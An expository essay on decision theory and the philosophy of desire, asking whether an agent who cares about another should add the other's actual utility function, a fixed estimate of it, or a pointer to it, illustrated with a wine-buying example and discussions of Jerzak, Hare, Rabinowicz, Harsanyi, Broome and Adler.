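# Mixing another agent's utility function into one's own: the function itself, an estimate of it, or a pointer to it

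## Three ways to care about what someone else wants

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and preferences relate to each other, and what they give the agent reason to choose. An agent is anyone, usually a person, who can deliberate and act. In textbook examples, agents mostly choose for themselves, such as between a taxi and a bus or between a safe bet and a risky one. But people also give weight to what others want. Friends do this when they buy presents, and business partners do it when they agree to pursue one joint aim instead of two rival ones.

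The theory describes each person's preferences with a numerical function, the utility function, and an agent who cares about someone else adds that person's function to her own. She rarely knows the other person's function exactly. She could add the function the other person really has, add her best guess at it, or aim at "whatever that person's function is" and go on treating her guess as a guess. If she knows the other person perfectly, she will make the same choice in all three cases. If she is mistaken, if she could learn more, or if the other person changes, her choices can differ a good deal, and so can the results for the other person.

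### What a utility function measures

An outcome is a full description of how things turn out, and a utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The numbers represent preferences, including preferences between gambles. When an act could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, each counted in proportion to its probability. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*,

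EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o given the act A. A utility function represents an agent's preferences if she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that such a function exists whenever preferences over gambles meet a short list of conditions, among them that the agent can compare any two options and never ranks options in a circle.

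Gambles also let us measure utility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't show whether she likes Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or barely more than Amsterdam. We can find out by offering her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raising the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale, so utilities of 0 for Amsterdam, 3/4 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff fit her preferences. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 fit too, because 4 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5 and the order of all gambles stays the same.

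Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the preferences it represents, so the function has no natural zero or unit. Utility is also a measure of preference, not something people collect. *Utility function*, a reference entry on the website LessWrong, gives the example of someone who pursues chocolate ice cream. She wants the ice cream, and the number only expresses how strongly she pursues it compared with other things.

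This matters when comparing two people. Two travellers could rank the three cities the same way and have the same point of indifference at 3/4, even though one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad of the three. The same numbers fit both of them. Their preferences alone don't settle whether sending the first traveller to Cardiff would do more good than sending the second, so adding their utility functions together requires a further assumption about how the two compare.

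### Putting Ben into Ann's goal

The sum itself is easy to write down. GuySrinivasan, in *Taking into account another’s preferences*, a forum post, defines the new goal as

U + aV,

where U is the agent's own utility function, V is the other person's, and a is the weight, the number that multiplies V before the agent adds it to U. Since V has no natural unit, the weight means nothing until someone fixes the scales. If Ann doubles every number in V and halves a, she has exactly the same goal as before. GuySrinivasan also worries that U may already contain some of V: a person who is fond of a friend already prefers, to some extent, that the friend gets what he wants, and would count him twice. The example below avoids this problem by giving Ann no relevant tastes of her own.

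One commenter on the post suspects that people do not, and maybe cannot, care about one another's utility functions as such, and that they care about happiness and well-being instead. These seem to be different things, since Ben might well prefer a wine that gives him a headache. This is a fair objection to U + aV as a description of human affection, but a weaker one to U + aV as an account of giving weight to what someone prefers, which is the subject here.

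Ann is buying a bottle of wine for Ben. The shop has a Zinfandel, a Sauvignon Blanc and a rosé, and she has no preference among them. She gives Ben's utility function a weight of 1. She knows that he is either a Zinfandel drinker or a Sauvignon drinker, and that he finds rosé acceptable either way. He is in fact a Zinfandel drinker, but Ann gives that a probability of only 45%. She could ring him and ask, which would lower her own utility by 1.

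| | Zinfandel | Sauvignon | Rosé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility if Ben is a Zinfandel drinker | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Utility if Ben is a Sauvignon drinker | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Average of the two, at 45% and 55% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6 |

The 6 for rosé means that Ben would be indifferent between getting rosé for sure and a lottery with a 60% chance of his favourite wine and a 40% chance of the one he dislikes. Ann's own function U varies only with the bother of the call. If she gives Ben's function a weight of 1 on these scales, the difference between his best and worst bottle matters as much to her as the bother of ten calls.

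What should she put in the place of V?

She might put in the actual function, the one that represents what Ben in fact prefers. That is the top row of the table. Ann then ranks Zinfandel first, buys it, and Ben gets 10. She has no need to call. (How she could come to hold this function, when she thinks the other one likelier, is a difficulty in its own right.)

Ann might instead put a fixed estimate of Ben's function into her own, so that later evidence about Ben does not change her goal. If she uses the function she thinks most likely, the Sauvignon drinker's, she buys the Sauvignon and Ben gets 0. A more cautious estimate is the average function in the bottom row, which ranks rosé highest, so she buys rosé and Ben gets 6.

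With either of these estimates, Ann has no reason to call Ben. Calling would lower her utility by 1, and no answer could change how she scores the bottles. Even if Ben rang her in the shop and mentioned that he loves Zinfandel, she would buy the same bottle as before. If she has adopted the Sauvignon drinker's function, she would do this knowing that Ben will dislike the wine.

The remaining option is a pointer, a goal that refers to Ben's utility function without spelling it out, such as "whatever Ben prefers". The word comes from programming, where a pointer is a variable that holds the address of a value instead of the value itself. *The Pointers Problem* uses it for the task of referring to a person's values, and treats that task, more than the values themselves, as the conceptually hard part. With a pointer in place of V, Ann calls Ben, because either answer would let her buy a bottle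 worth 10 to him. He tells her he prefers the Zinfandel, and she buys it. Ben gets 10, and Ann's total is 9 after the cost of the call.

| What Ann puts in the place of V | Does she call? | She buys | Ben gets | Less the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual function | No | Zinfandel | 10 | 10 |
| Likeliest function, as a fixed estimate | No | Sauvignon | 0 | 0 |
| Average function, as a fixed estimate | No | Rosé | 6 | 6 |
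| Pointer | Yes | Zinfandel | 10 | 9 |

### An estimate as a belief, and an estimate as a goal

Even with a pointer, Ann needs an estimate. She still thinks there is a 45% chance that Ben is a Zinfandel drinker, and she uses that number whenever she has to act on what she knows. If her phone is dead, for example, she works out the expected utility of each bottle: 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 0 = 4.5 for the Zinfandel, 0.45 × 0 + 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 for the Sauvignon, and 6 for the rosé. She buys the rosé because it has the highest expected utility. The average function gives the same three numbers, so someone watching her could not tell whether she had adopted that function as her goal or was aiming at Ben's real preferences as well as she could with what she knew.

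The difference is in the role of the 45%. For Ann with a pointer, it is a probability, so when Ben tells her that he likes Zinfandel, it rises to 100% and the bottles now score 10, 0 and 6. For Ann with the average function, it is a coefficient in the definition of what she wants. Ben's answer doesn't change it, even though it may have started as a probability.

The same difference shows up in the mathematics as a difference in what the goal is a function of. Write V_Z for the Zinfandel drinker's function and V_S for the Sauvignon drinker's. The fixed average is

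0.45 · V_Z(wine) + 0.55 · V_S(wine),

which depends on the bottle and nothing else. The pointer is

V_t(wine), where t is the kind of drinker Ben really is,

and this depends on the bottle and on a fact about Ben. Since an outcome is a full description of how things turn out, it includes Ben's tastes, so the pointer is a perfectly ordinary utility function over outcomes. Decision theory needs no new machinery to handle it.

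A pointer does not protect Ann from error. Suppose she is wrongly certain that Ben is a Sauvignon drinker. She sees no use in calling, buys the Sauvignon, and Ben gets 0, just as if she had adopted the Sauvignon drinker's function. The two cases differ only once Ben makes a face at the first sip. With a pointer, Ann has failed by her own standard, so she will buy something else next time. If she had adopted the fixed estimate, she would have failed only by Ben's standard, because she would have wanted him to have Sauvignon.

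Both of Ben's rows in the table run from 0 to 10, so they give pleasing him completely the same value whichever kind of drinker he is. His preferences don't require that. Doubling the Sauvignon drinker's numbers, to 0, 20 and 12, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, but the average becomes 4.5 for the Zinfandel, 11 for the Sauvignon and 9.3 for the rosé, and the Sauvignon wins. Ann's choice under uncertainty therefore depends on a normalisation, a rule that fixes the scale of each candidate function so that she can add them up. This is true whether she has the fixed average or a pointer and a dead phone. Once she has Ben's answer, only one row counts, and its scale doesn't affect which bottle ranks first.

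### "Ann wants the wine Ben likes"

Philosophers of language have long known of a similar ambiguity. The standard example, presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, is W. V. Quine's sentence "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". It could mean that Ralph believes there are spies, as most people do, or that he believes a particular person is a spy. The general reading is de dicto (roughly, "about the statement") and the particular one is de re ("about the thing"). One way to tell them apart is to replace a description of the thing with another description of the same thing, which keeps a true sentence true on a de re reading but may make it false on a de dicto reading.

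"Ann wants the wine Ben likes" can be read de dicto or de re. Read de dicto, it means that Ann wants whichever wine fits the description "the wine Ben likes". If that wine is the Zinfandel, it does not follow that she wants the Zinfandel, because she may not know that Ben likes it. Read de re, the sentence means that Ann wants the particular wine that Ben in fact likes. This could be true even if she had never thought about Ben.

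Ann has the de dicto desire if she uses a pointer to Ben's function. If she uses the actual function, she has the de re desire, because she wants the Zinfandel and that is what Ben likes. If she has adopted the Sauvignon drinker's function, she wants the Sauvignon, and the sentence is false on both readings. Her wish to please Ben may explain how she came to want the Sauvignon, but that wish is no longer part of her goal.

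Ann's errand is a variation on a case from the literature on the verb "to want". In *Two Ways to Want?*, Jerzak (2018) describes himself in a grocery store, choosing a wine he has been told to bring to a dinner. He likes all wines equally and cares only about what his companions will enjoy. He has narrowed the choice to a Zinfandel and a Sauvignon Blanc. His companions would prefer the Zinfandel, but he doesn't know that. An onlooker who knows the facts can naturally say, "He doesn't know it, but he wants the Zinfandel." The onlooker can't say that he believes the Zinfandel is the wine to get, because he doesn't believe that. And if the companions' tastes changed, it would be right to say that he wants the Sauvignon Blanc, even though nothing in his mind had changed.

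Jerzak calls this the advisory use of "wants". What a person wants in this sense depends partly on facts he doesn't know, and the speaker is usually someone better informed who is giving advice, such as a sommelier or a subway worker. The predictive use explains or forecasts what people do, so the speaker has to go by what the person himself believes. If Ann has a pointer and her phone is dead, she wants the rosé in the predictive sense and will buy it. In the advisory sense she wants the Zinfandel, and a shop assistant who knows Ben could tell her so.

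On a common account, proposed by the linguist Dmitry Levinson, a person wants something if it has a higher expected utility than its absence, calculated from that person's own utilities and probabilities. Jerzak keeps the person's utilities but bases the probabilities on the information available to those discussing her. The rosé has an expected utility of 6, while the Zinfandel has 4.5 by Ann's probabilities and 10 by the assistant's, so "Ann wants the Zinfandel" is true on Jerzak's account.

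The information need not be perfect. In another of Jerzak's cases, someone turns down house insurance as slightly too expensive, and a friend who knows that arsonists have just moved to town whispers to him that he does want the policy. The house will probably survive, and it does. The advice was still good, and Jerzak thinks it was true when the friend gave it. So the advisory use combines a person's goal with the best evidence at hand, much as Ann does after her call, rather than simply reporting what would have turned out best.

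The paper relies mainly on two conditionals: if his comrades prefer the Zinfandel, he wants the Zinfandel, and if they prefer the Sauvignon, he wants the Sauvignon. Jerzak takes both to be plainly true of the man in the store. They are also a good test for a pointer. Both hold of Ann if she is aiming at whatever Ben prefers. If she has adopted the Sauvignon drinker's function, the Zinfandel conditional fails, because she ranks the Sauvignon first whatever we suppose about Ben. On learning that he has the wrong bottle, Jerzak's shopper would naturally admit that he hadn't wanted it after all. It would be odd for him to insist that he had bought exactly what he wanted and had since changed his mind. But if Ann were using a fixed estimate, she could truthfully say that she had bought exactly what she wanted, and she would still want it.

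The advisory use and the de re reading both attach the desire to a particular bottle, but Jerzak considers the likeness superficial. Suppose Susan believes that all Minnesotans are nice and has never heard of Fred, who is from Minnesota. One can then say that Susan thinks Fred is nice. But one can't say this if she has met Fred, without learning where he is from, and found nothing nice about him. In the parallel case, where the shopper is convinced that his friends prefer the Sauvignon, one can still say "He wants the Zinfandel." The sentence seems to rest on his de dicto wish to bring whatever they like, together with the facts about what they like.

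Jerzak prefers the radical view that only the advisory use of "wants" is literally true. On this view, a shopper who reaches for the Sauvignon by mistake does not, strictly speaking, want it, and people who say that he does are describing the world as it looks to him. Jerzak compares this to a case in which two detectives have already removed the loot and are watching the thief dig for it. One explains that the thief "knows" the treasure is there, but can go on to say that the thief doesn't really know it. Jerzak thinks, a little tentatively, that one can likewise go on to say that the shopper doesn't really want the Sauvignon. His fallback is that "wants" is ambiguous.

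Zyglewicz, in *Wanting is Not Expected Utility*, points out that "really" can just as well be used to make the opposite claim. We can say that a woman at the wine shelf doesn't really want the Malbec her friends would enjoy, because she has no idea which wine they prefer. That seems right, and it removes much of the support for the radical answer. Zyglewicz also has a counterexample to any account of "wants" in terms of expected utility. Susan wants to date someone tall, and on principle has no preference about nationality. She then learns that the Dutch are the tallest people on average. This raises the expected utility of dating a Dutch person, but it still sounds false to say that she wants to date one.

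Limited evidence from other languages supports the same conclusion. Jerzak reports from informal surveys that the advisory use is hard or impossible to hear in German, Spanish and French. Zyglewicz found from speakers of six languages, including Hindi, Korean and Polish, that it is less readily available in those languages than in English. "Want" in English once meant "lack" or "need", and Zyglewicz suggests that the advisory use may be a remnant of that meaning. If so, Ann at the shelf wants a wine that Ben likes, and she needs the Zinfandel.

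## Whether an agent can hold another's actual utility function

In the wine shop, Ann did best when her goal included Ben's actual utility function, but it is hard to see how she could have got it. She can't look inside Ben's head, and she chooses a bottle using only what is in her own.

### The argument from access

An agent computes only with what she represents, which means her own beliefs, memories and preferences. Ben's utility function isn't among them. Ann has at most an estimate of it, so she can add only that estimate to U. On this argument, "adopting Ben's actual function" just means adopting an estimate of it.

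In an online discussion of how to compare different people's utilities, one participant wrote that his opinions about whom to help are opinions about his own utility, and that he has no access to anyone else's. He therefore leaves other people's preferences, and his predictions of them, out of his goal and includes only what he thinks they ought to prefer. This is usually close enough to what they do prefer for him to pass as an altruist. He gives people a weight that falls steeply with their emotional distance from him, and he offers this as a description of himself, not as a rule for others.

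The reply he received conceded that the formal model of adding up utilities assumes access to them. But a person can coherently try to respect preferences she doesn't know exactly, by treating a principle such as "prefer any change that helps someone and harms no one" as an ideal to approximate. She already idealises in this way when she describes herself as having a utility function.

An outcome can be better by Ann's own goal even if she can't work out that it is. With a pointer and a dead phone, she can't tell in the shop that the Zinfandel would be better by that goal, so she buys the rosé. The access argument therefore shows that Ann has to choose by her estimates, but not that her estimates are what she cares about.

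An agent can care about another's actual utility function while having only an estimate of it, just as she can care about anything else in the outside world. Ann presumably wants her house not to burn down while she is shopping. She has only her own picture of the house to reason with, but that doesn't mean she cares only about the picture. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of hoping that someone who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life, which one may never find out. The essay also explains how goals like this can guide choices. An agent doesn't need to compute a utility function in full to maximise it, only to know how it changes with the things her actions affect. Ann can choose between three bottles of wine for Ben by knowing how they compare under his function, even though it may cover every wine in France.

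The participant's goal of satisfying the preferences Ben ought to have is also coherent, but lack of access to his actual preferences is a poor reason for having it. What Ben ought to prefer presumably depends on facts about him, such as whether red wine gives him headaches, and other people have no better access to his headaches than to his tastes. The goal also differs from giving weight to what Ben does prefer. If Ann thinks Ben should prefer Sauvignon with fish, and he calls to tell her he wants the Zinfandel, she can buy the Sauvignon and count that as a success.

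The reply works better for the pointer than for the actual function. Ann cannot follow the instruction "Put Ben's actual function in the place of V" as it stands. She can either write down the function she believes is his, which is a fixed estimate, or refer to his function, which is a pointer. A fixed estimate might still be exactly right. Two people can have the same preferences, and if a persuasive shop assistant talked Ann into wanting Ben to have the Zinfandel, she would have the right numbers by luck. If she knew Ben extremely well, her having the right numbers could be more than luck. But even with excellent evidence, an exact copy requires more than it might seem.

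### What a true copy needs

Ben's utility function assigns numbers to outcomes as Ben distinguishes them. Suppose he gives 10 to one producer's Zinfandel and 2 to another's, while Ann doesn't distinguish between producers. No single number for "Zinfandel" is correct for both. If she uses the average, 6, she has treated the two producers as equally likely and built that guess into her goal. If the shop stocks only the Zinfandel he rates at 2, Ben would much rather have the rosé, which he rates at 6, but Ann's copy ranks the two bottles as equal. She has to learn to draw Ben's distinctions before she can copy his preferences about them.

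Pronouns cause a different kind of failure. Suppose one bottle of wine is left and Ben's wish is "that I get the wine". If Ann copies this wish word for word, she will want the wine for herself. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) gives the example of two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong". If they live in different countries, they have different preferences, and replacing "my" with what it refers to would make the difference visible. The paper is mainly about agents who may have exact duplicates. If these agents are selfish, each duplicate wants "everything to me", so they disagree about which states of the world are better.

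There is a standard way to write this down, which Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, apply to preferences. A centred world is a pair (x, i), where x is a possible world and i is the individual in it from whose position one considers it. "I get the wine" is true at (x, i) if i gets the wine in x. When Ben compares two ordinary outcomes x and y, he is comparing (x, Ben) with (y, Ben). So if V is Ben's function over centred worlds, what Ann needs in her goal is

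V(x, Ben), and not V(x, Ann).

In words, she has to replace "I" with "Ben". This works well for an onlooker, but it would not always work for Ben himself. Greaves and Lederman recall the philosopher John Perry's story of noticing that someone in a supermarket was spilling sugar, without realising that it was him. The thought "I am making a mess" made him straighten the sack in his cart, but "John Perry is making a mess" would not have been enough if he had forgotten his own name.

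Swapping in a name may also leave a choice of which name to use. If Ben, who is French, wants his country to win the World Cup, Ann could write down "that Ben's country wins" or "that France wins", which describe the same outcome only until Ben emigrates.

Ann also needs the concepts in which Ben's preferences are defined, which is the main topic of *The Pointers Problem*. The essay treats a person as an agent with a world-model, a network of variables that represent things in the world and how they affect each other. A few variables are observations, such as the light that reaches the eye. Most are latent variables, such as trees, cars, and other people's moods, which the agent infers from the observations. People's values mostly depend on latent variables. For example, someone who wants her friends to be happy wants them to actually be happy, not just to smile. So the inputs to her utility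 function are variables in her world-model, which she takes to be things in the world itself.

She is often right about that. The concept of a tree, for example, refers to a pattern that repeats all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different world-model could recognise that pattern. The concept of a ghost, however, probably doesn't refer to anything.

Suppose Ben believes that his grandfather's ghost lives in the cellar, and he wants the ghost to be happy. He thinks it likes Zinfandel. Ann doesn't believe in ghosts. If she adopts Ben's world-model along with his preferences, she will start leaving wine in the cellar, and she will make bad predictions about anything involving ghosts. If she keeps her own world-model, the function she copied has an input that nothing in her model can supply. The essay describes this dilemma for an AI meant to help a person, and compares it to asking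 a program to imitate a text-search tool without giving it access to any text.

Ann might decide that the ghost's happiness counts for nothing, or that what Ben really wants is to honour his grandfather. Either could be sensible, but she would be interpreting Ben's function, not copying it. She would still have to interpret it if she used a pointer, since "whatever Ben prefers" also has to refer to something, but she could wait until she had talked to him.

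She couldn't fill these gaps by watching Ben. She can't learn from his choices how he values things he can't affect, such as the happiness of people he will never meet. His choices also depend on his estimates, not just his preferences. The essay opens with a person who ranks possible worlds by looking at pictures of them. This person ranks a world with a hidden genocide as high as one without, because the pictures don't show the genocide, but would still prefer the world without it. Similarly, Ben may keep choosing a wine because the label misleads him about what is in the bottle, and Ann would then copy his mistake.

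Finally, Ann needs a scale, since 20, 0 and 12 fit Ben's preferences as well as 10, 0 and 6 do. The choice of scale matters only because she cares about other things besides Ben's utility. Suppose the only Zinfandel is in another shop, and the detour would lower her own utility by 5. On the smaller numbers, Ben gains 4 from getting the Zinfandel instead of the rosé, so she doesn't go. On the larger numbers he gains 8, so she goes. She can't work out which numbers to use from Ben's preferences, however much she knows about them. She needs a normalisation, and there are several competing rules for choosing one.

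### A perfect copy of a changing taste

Suppose Ann meets all of these requirements. Her copy is then correct for Ben as he is on that day. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, uses an example that shows how it can go out of date. A person's preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on his age t:

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) · log c + (1 − t/100) · log e.

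The older he is, the more comfort counts. Suppose that Ben is like this, and that Ann can plan either a quiet evening with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, or a lively one with 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement. With natural logarithms, the numbers are:

| Ben's age | Quiet evening | Lively evening |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.81 | 3.97 |
| 70 | 3.97 | 3.81 |

If Ann copies Ben's utility function exactly when he is 30, she will still be planning lively evenings when he is 70. Her copy still matches the function he had at 30, but his function has changed since then.

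Ann could try to copy the whole formula, with his age in it, so that her copy changes when he does. This can work, but Broome's paper is about a trap in it. The semicolon in U(c, e; t) separates the objects of Ben's preferences, which are comfort and excitement, from a cause of them, which is his age. For an evening with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, the formula gives 3.81 at age 30 and 3.97 at age 70. It doesn't follow that Ben likes growing old. The same preferences, changing with age in the same way, also fit the formula

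V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) · log e,

which gives 12.70 for the same evening at age 30 and 5.68 at age 70. If Ann treated his age as one more thing to have preferences about, she would want him to be older on one formula and younger on the other, although both formulas describe him equally well.

Ann can't do much about Ben's age, but she can influence other causes of his tastes. Broome also considers a person for whom comfort is addictive, so that how much he has affects how much he wants. If Ben is like this and Ann decides how much comfort he gets, she also affects which utility function he has. The formula contains a separate ranking for each value of the cause, but it doesn't show which ranking would be better for Ben to have. That question, and whether Ann should follow a taste that has changed, are separate from what he prefers now.

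### Hare on knowing what someone prefers

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare offered a view that would bring Ben's preferences into Ann's goal in another way. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he held that nobody can fully know what another person prefers without acquiring a matching preference. On his view, once Ann fully understands how much Ben wants the Zinfandel, she will want, just as strongly, to get it if she were in his place, with his body, character, beliefs and tastes rather than her own. The philosopher Allan Gibbard named this principle Conditional Reflection.

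Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, explains that Hare took the principle to be a conceptual truth. Hare thought the word "I" is partly prescriptive, so calling someone "I", even hypothetically, already means siding with what that person wants. If Hare is right, knowing a preference is closer to having it than the access argument suggests.

But the preference that Ann acquires is about a case in which she is Ben. She isn't Ben, so she can buy the Sauvignon without frustrating it. Similarly, a good poker player may understand perfectly how much her opponent wants to win, and even agree that she would want to win as badly if she were him, but still take his money.

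This is a gap in Hare's larger argument from the nature of moral judgement to preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, added together. Rabinowicz credits G. F. Schueler (1984) and Ingmar Persson (1989) with discovering the gap, and illustrates it with a trip to the office. A teacher wants to cycle there, and his preference has a strength of 4. Two students, John and Mary, are waiting for him and want him to take the car. Their preferences against cycling have strengths of 3 and 2. Like Hare, Rabinowicz assumes that everyone's preferences are on a common scale. A preference utilitarian adds 4 − 3 − 2 = −1 and concludes that the teacher should drive.

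Hare's teacher imagines being John and then being Mary. He ends up with a preference of +4 about the actual case, −3 about the case in which he is John, and −2 about the case in which he is Mary. Hare thought the teacher could now weigh these against each other, as he would weigh his own wish for exercise against his wish for a dry shirt. But the three preferences, unlike those two wishes, are about different situations. If the teacher cycles, he satisfies his preference about the actual case, and the other two concern cases that never occur.

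Hare could answer that a moral judgement has to be universal, so the teacher must prescribe the same act for all three cases. The teacher could then extend his strongest preference to the other cases and check whether it outweighs the opposing preference in each. With only one other person, this gives the utilitarian result. With two, it fails, because the +4 is compared with −3 in one case and −2 in another, and John's and Mary's preferences are never added together. Persson suggested that the teacher should pretend not to know which of the three people he is, and give each an equal chance. The average is then −1/3, so he drives. Hare didn't want moral reasoning to depend on pretence, and Rabinowicz agrees that if people only pretend to accept the premises, they won't really accept the conclusion.

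In a joint paper of 1996, Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried to close the gap in a different way. They treated the three preferences as a point in space, (+4, −3, −2). The teacher needs a uniform preference (x, x, x), and he should change his mind as little as possible to get there. On the ordinary, Euclidean measure of distance, he has to minimise

(x − 4)² + (x + 3)² + (x + 2)²,

which is smallest when 3x + 1 = 0, so x = −1/3. In general, the nearest uniform point is always the average, and the average has the same sign as the utilitarian's sum.

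By 2009, Rabinowicz was no longer satisfied with this. One of his doubts is about the measure of distance. The city-block measure adds up the sizes of the three changes without squaring them, and another measure counts only the largest change. Here is what each of them recommends in the example, and what it would recommend if the teacher's wish to cycle had a strength of 6:

| Measure of distance | Uniform preference with +4 | Uniform preference with +6 |
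|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | −1/3 (drive) | +1/3 (cycle) |
| City-block | −2 (drive) | −2 (drive) |
| Largest single change | +1/2 (cycle) | +3/2 (cycle) |

Only the Euclidean measure gives the utilitarian answer in both cases. It gives extra weight to large changes and so avoids overriding anyone's preference by a wide margin, which looks like a concern for fairness. Utilitarians don't share this concern, because they count only the total. Rabinowicz says he wishes he knew why the measure that seems to reflect fairness is the one that gives the utilitarian answer. He also doubts the principle of minimal change itself. It is less clear what a person loses by giving up a preference than by giving up a belief, which is something she takes to be true.

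Rabinowicz considers an alternative suggested by Daniel Elstein, in which the teacher first turns each of his three preferences into a provisional moral judgement that applies to all three cases, and only then adds them up. This makes the conflict real, and the sum is −1 in every case. But Rabinowicz doesn't know how to justify turning a preference into even a provisional moral judgement before the weighing has begun.

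Zeno Vendler proposed a way to remove the problem. On his view, someone who imagines being John imagines the same situation from another perspective, rather than a different situation, so the preferences conflict after all. Rabinowicz finds this attractive but thinks it undermines Conditional Reflection. People endorse the preferences they would have in other circumstances because they care about themselves, and after a mere change of perspective, the preferences they imagine are somebody else's. So either the teacher imagines a different case, and his preferences don't conflict, or he imagines the same case from someone else's perspective, and he has no reason to adopt the preferences he finds there.

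This seems to me the right diagnosis for Ann as well.

By imagining Ben's wish for Zinfandel, she may learn what he wants and how badly. But his wish can affect what she buys only if she also cares about him, and the thought experiment doesn't make her care.

Conditional Reflection is doubtful even for hypothetical cases. Rabinowicz points out that if he had a sadistic disposition, he would wish to cause pain, but knowing this doesn't make him now wish to cause pain in the case where he is a sadist. He suggests that the principle may need restrictions and may be a requirement of rationality instead of a conceptual truth. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, is undecided about whether people can keep a critical distance from preferences they imagine having, which Hare denied. Daskal also thinks that when people undervalue themselves, perhaps because of their upbringing,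 others may have to reflect what they would ask for if they had a better sense of their own worth. That may well be kinder, but Ann would then take over a corrected version of Ben's function, not the actual one.

### Preferences about being someone else

The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to compare different people's utilities. If it worked, it would give Ann the scale she lacks. It relies on extended preferences, which are about outcomes paired with people rather than outcomes alone. Ann might prefer drinking Zinfandel as Ben, with Ben's tastes, to drinking tea as herself, with her own tastes. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler 2014) reports that Harsanyi thought people form these preferences by "imaginative empathy". They put themselves in another person's position, including that person's education, values and psychological make-up,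 and ask what they would then prefer.

If Ann also has preferences about gambles between such pairs, they yield a single utility function v(x; i) for being person i in outcome x. This function puts Ben's pleasure in the Zinfandel and Ann's annoyance at the detour on one scale. Harsanyi also thought that everyone has the same underlying extended preferences. Ann would then not need to copy Ben's function, because v(x; Ben) would already be part of her own.

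He argued that differences in preference have causes. If Ann and Ben disagree about wine, something such as their upbringing or their taste buds makes them disagree. If the description of what they are choosing between includes all of these causes, nothing remains to make them disagree.

Broome replies that this ignores the semicolon. A complete psychology might provide a single formula that gives anyone's extended preferences, given everything that has shaped that person, but the formula would still give a different ranking for each set of causes. Thinking about a cause doesn't free anyone from its influence. Broome would rather live as an academic, with an academic's characteristics and working conditions, than as a financial adviser with an adviser's. He expects an adviser to prefer the opposite. He knows that he wouldn't value knowledge as he does now if he were an adviser, but he prefers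 the academic's life because he values knowledge now.

Broome finds another argument mixed in with this one. If Ann took on every one of Ben's characteristics, nothing of Ann would be left, so that life would be exactly as good for her as it is for Ben. The same is true for anyone else who imagines being him. If people always prefer what would be better for them, they must therefore all rank such lives in the same way. Broome accepts everything but the last step. People can be wrong about what is good for them, so at most their rational and well-informed preferences would have to agree. He sees nothing irrational or ill-informed in either the academic's love of knowledge or the adviser's love of luxury. Life contains different kinds of goods, and he doubts that there is always a fact about which mixture is better. In a later paper, *Extended preferences* (1998), Broome concludes that comparisons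 between people need a basis other than preferences.

Adler has a different objection, that the thought experiment may ask for the impossible. He imagines Sue Dean, born in 1980, who has to compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's by imagining herself in each. Plausibly, nobody could have been born in a different millennium and still be the same person. If so, Sue Dean could not possibly have ruled ancient Egypt, and she can't have a sensible preference about doing so.

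Adler considers several repairs. Sue could leave out any of Cleopatra's characteristics that she couldn't possibly have, but some of these might affect how well Cleopatra's life goes. She could think "I am the queen of Egypt" without thinking that Sue Dean is, as an actor might. But then she is judging a fiction, and people often prefer the more dramatic of two fictional lives even when they would hate to live it. Or she could imagine that she has forgotten who she is, which makes both lives seem like real possibilities. But then she lacks information about herself that she needs for a well-informed preference.

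Greaves and Lederman think this difficulty is smaller than it looks. They treat Sue's preference as a ranking of centred worlds. She ranks the world with Cleopatra at its centre against the world with Shakespeare at its centre, and she can do this without being Cleopatra. She doesn't have to forget who she is either, because people can prefer things they know to be false. For example, a sick person who knows she won't recover can still prefer to be well.

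Greaves and Lederman think extended preferences make sense but don't provide a good basis for comparing people. They reject the claim that everyone's extended preferences coincide, and they argue that any theory built on these preferences must accept one of three unattractive results. It may contradict what people prefer about their own lives, leave a great many comparisons between people undecided, or make the connection between preferences and well-being strangely circular and ungrounded.

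The conflict with people's own preferences is a problem for Ann in particular. If she imagines being Ben with Ben's palate, she will probably rank the wines as he does, but it is less certain that she will share his ranking when it depends on values. Someone who cares about knowledge as much as Broome does might imagine being the financial adviser and still prefer a life with some time for study to one with a bigger house, while the adviser prefers the life with the bigger house. So even Ann's extended preferences about Ben's life can differ from Ben's utility function.

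Adler's own proposal is to replace empathy with sympathy. Sue considers Cleopatra's life as someone who cares about Cleopatra and asks what she would want for her, rather than imagining being her. Greaves and Lederman object that this reduces comparisons between different people to Sue's beliefs about who is better off, so it can't explain what being better off is. This is a serious objection to a theory of well-being, but it matters less to Ann, who only wants to give weight to what Ben prefers and can let his preferences settle which bottle is better for him. She still has to decide for herself how much weight to give them.

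### Agents whose preferences others can read

Literal copying is possible if one agent can read another's preferences directly. Suppose Ann and Ben are computer programs that order wine, and each consults its own table of utilities for every order. Ann can open Ben's table and copy the numbers. The access argument doesn't apply here, because what is in Ben's memory is now in hers too. She also has to be able to change her own goal, which people can't easily do. Armstrong mentions in passing that agents with access to their own motivations or decision procedures could rewire themselves, as one way to commit to later decisions.

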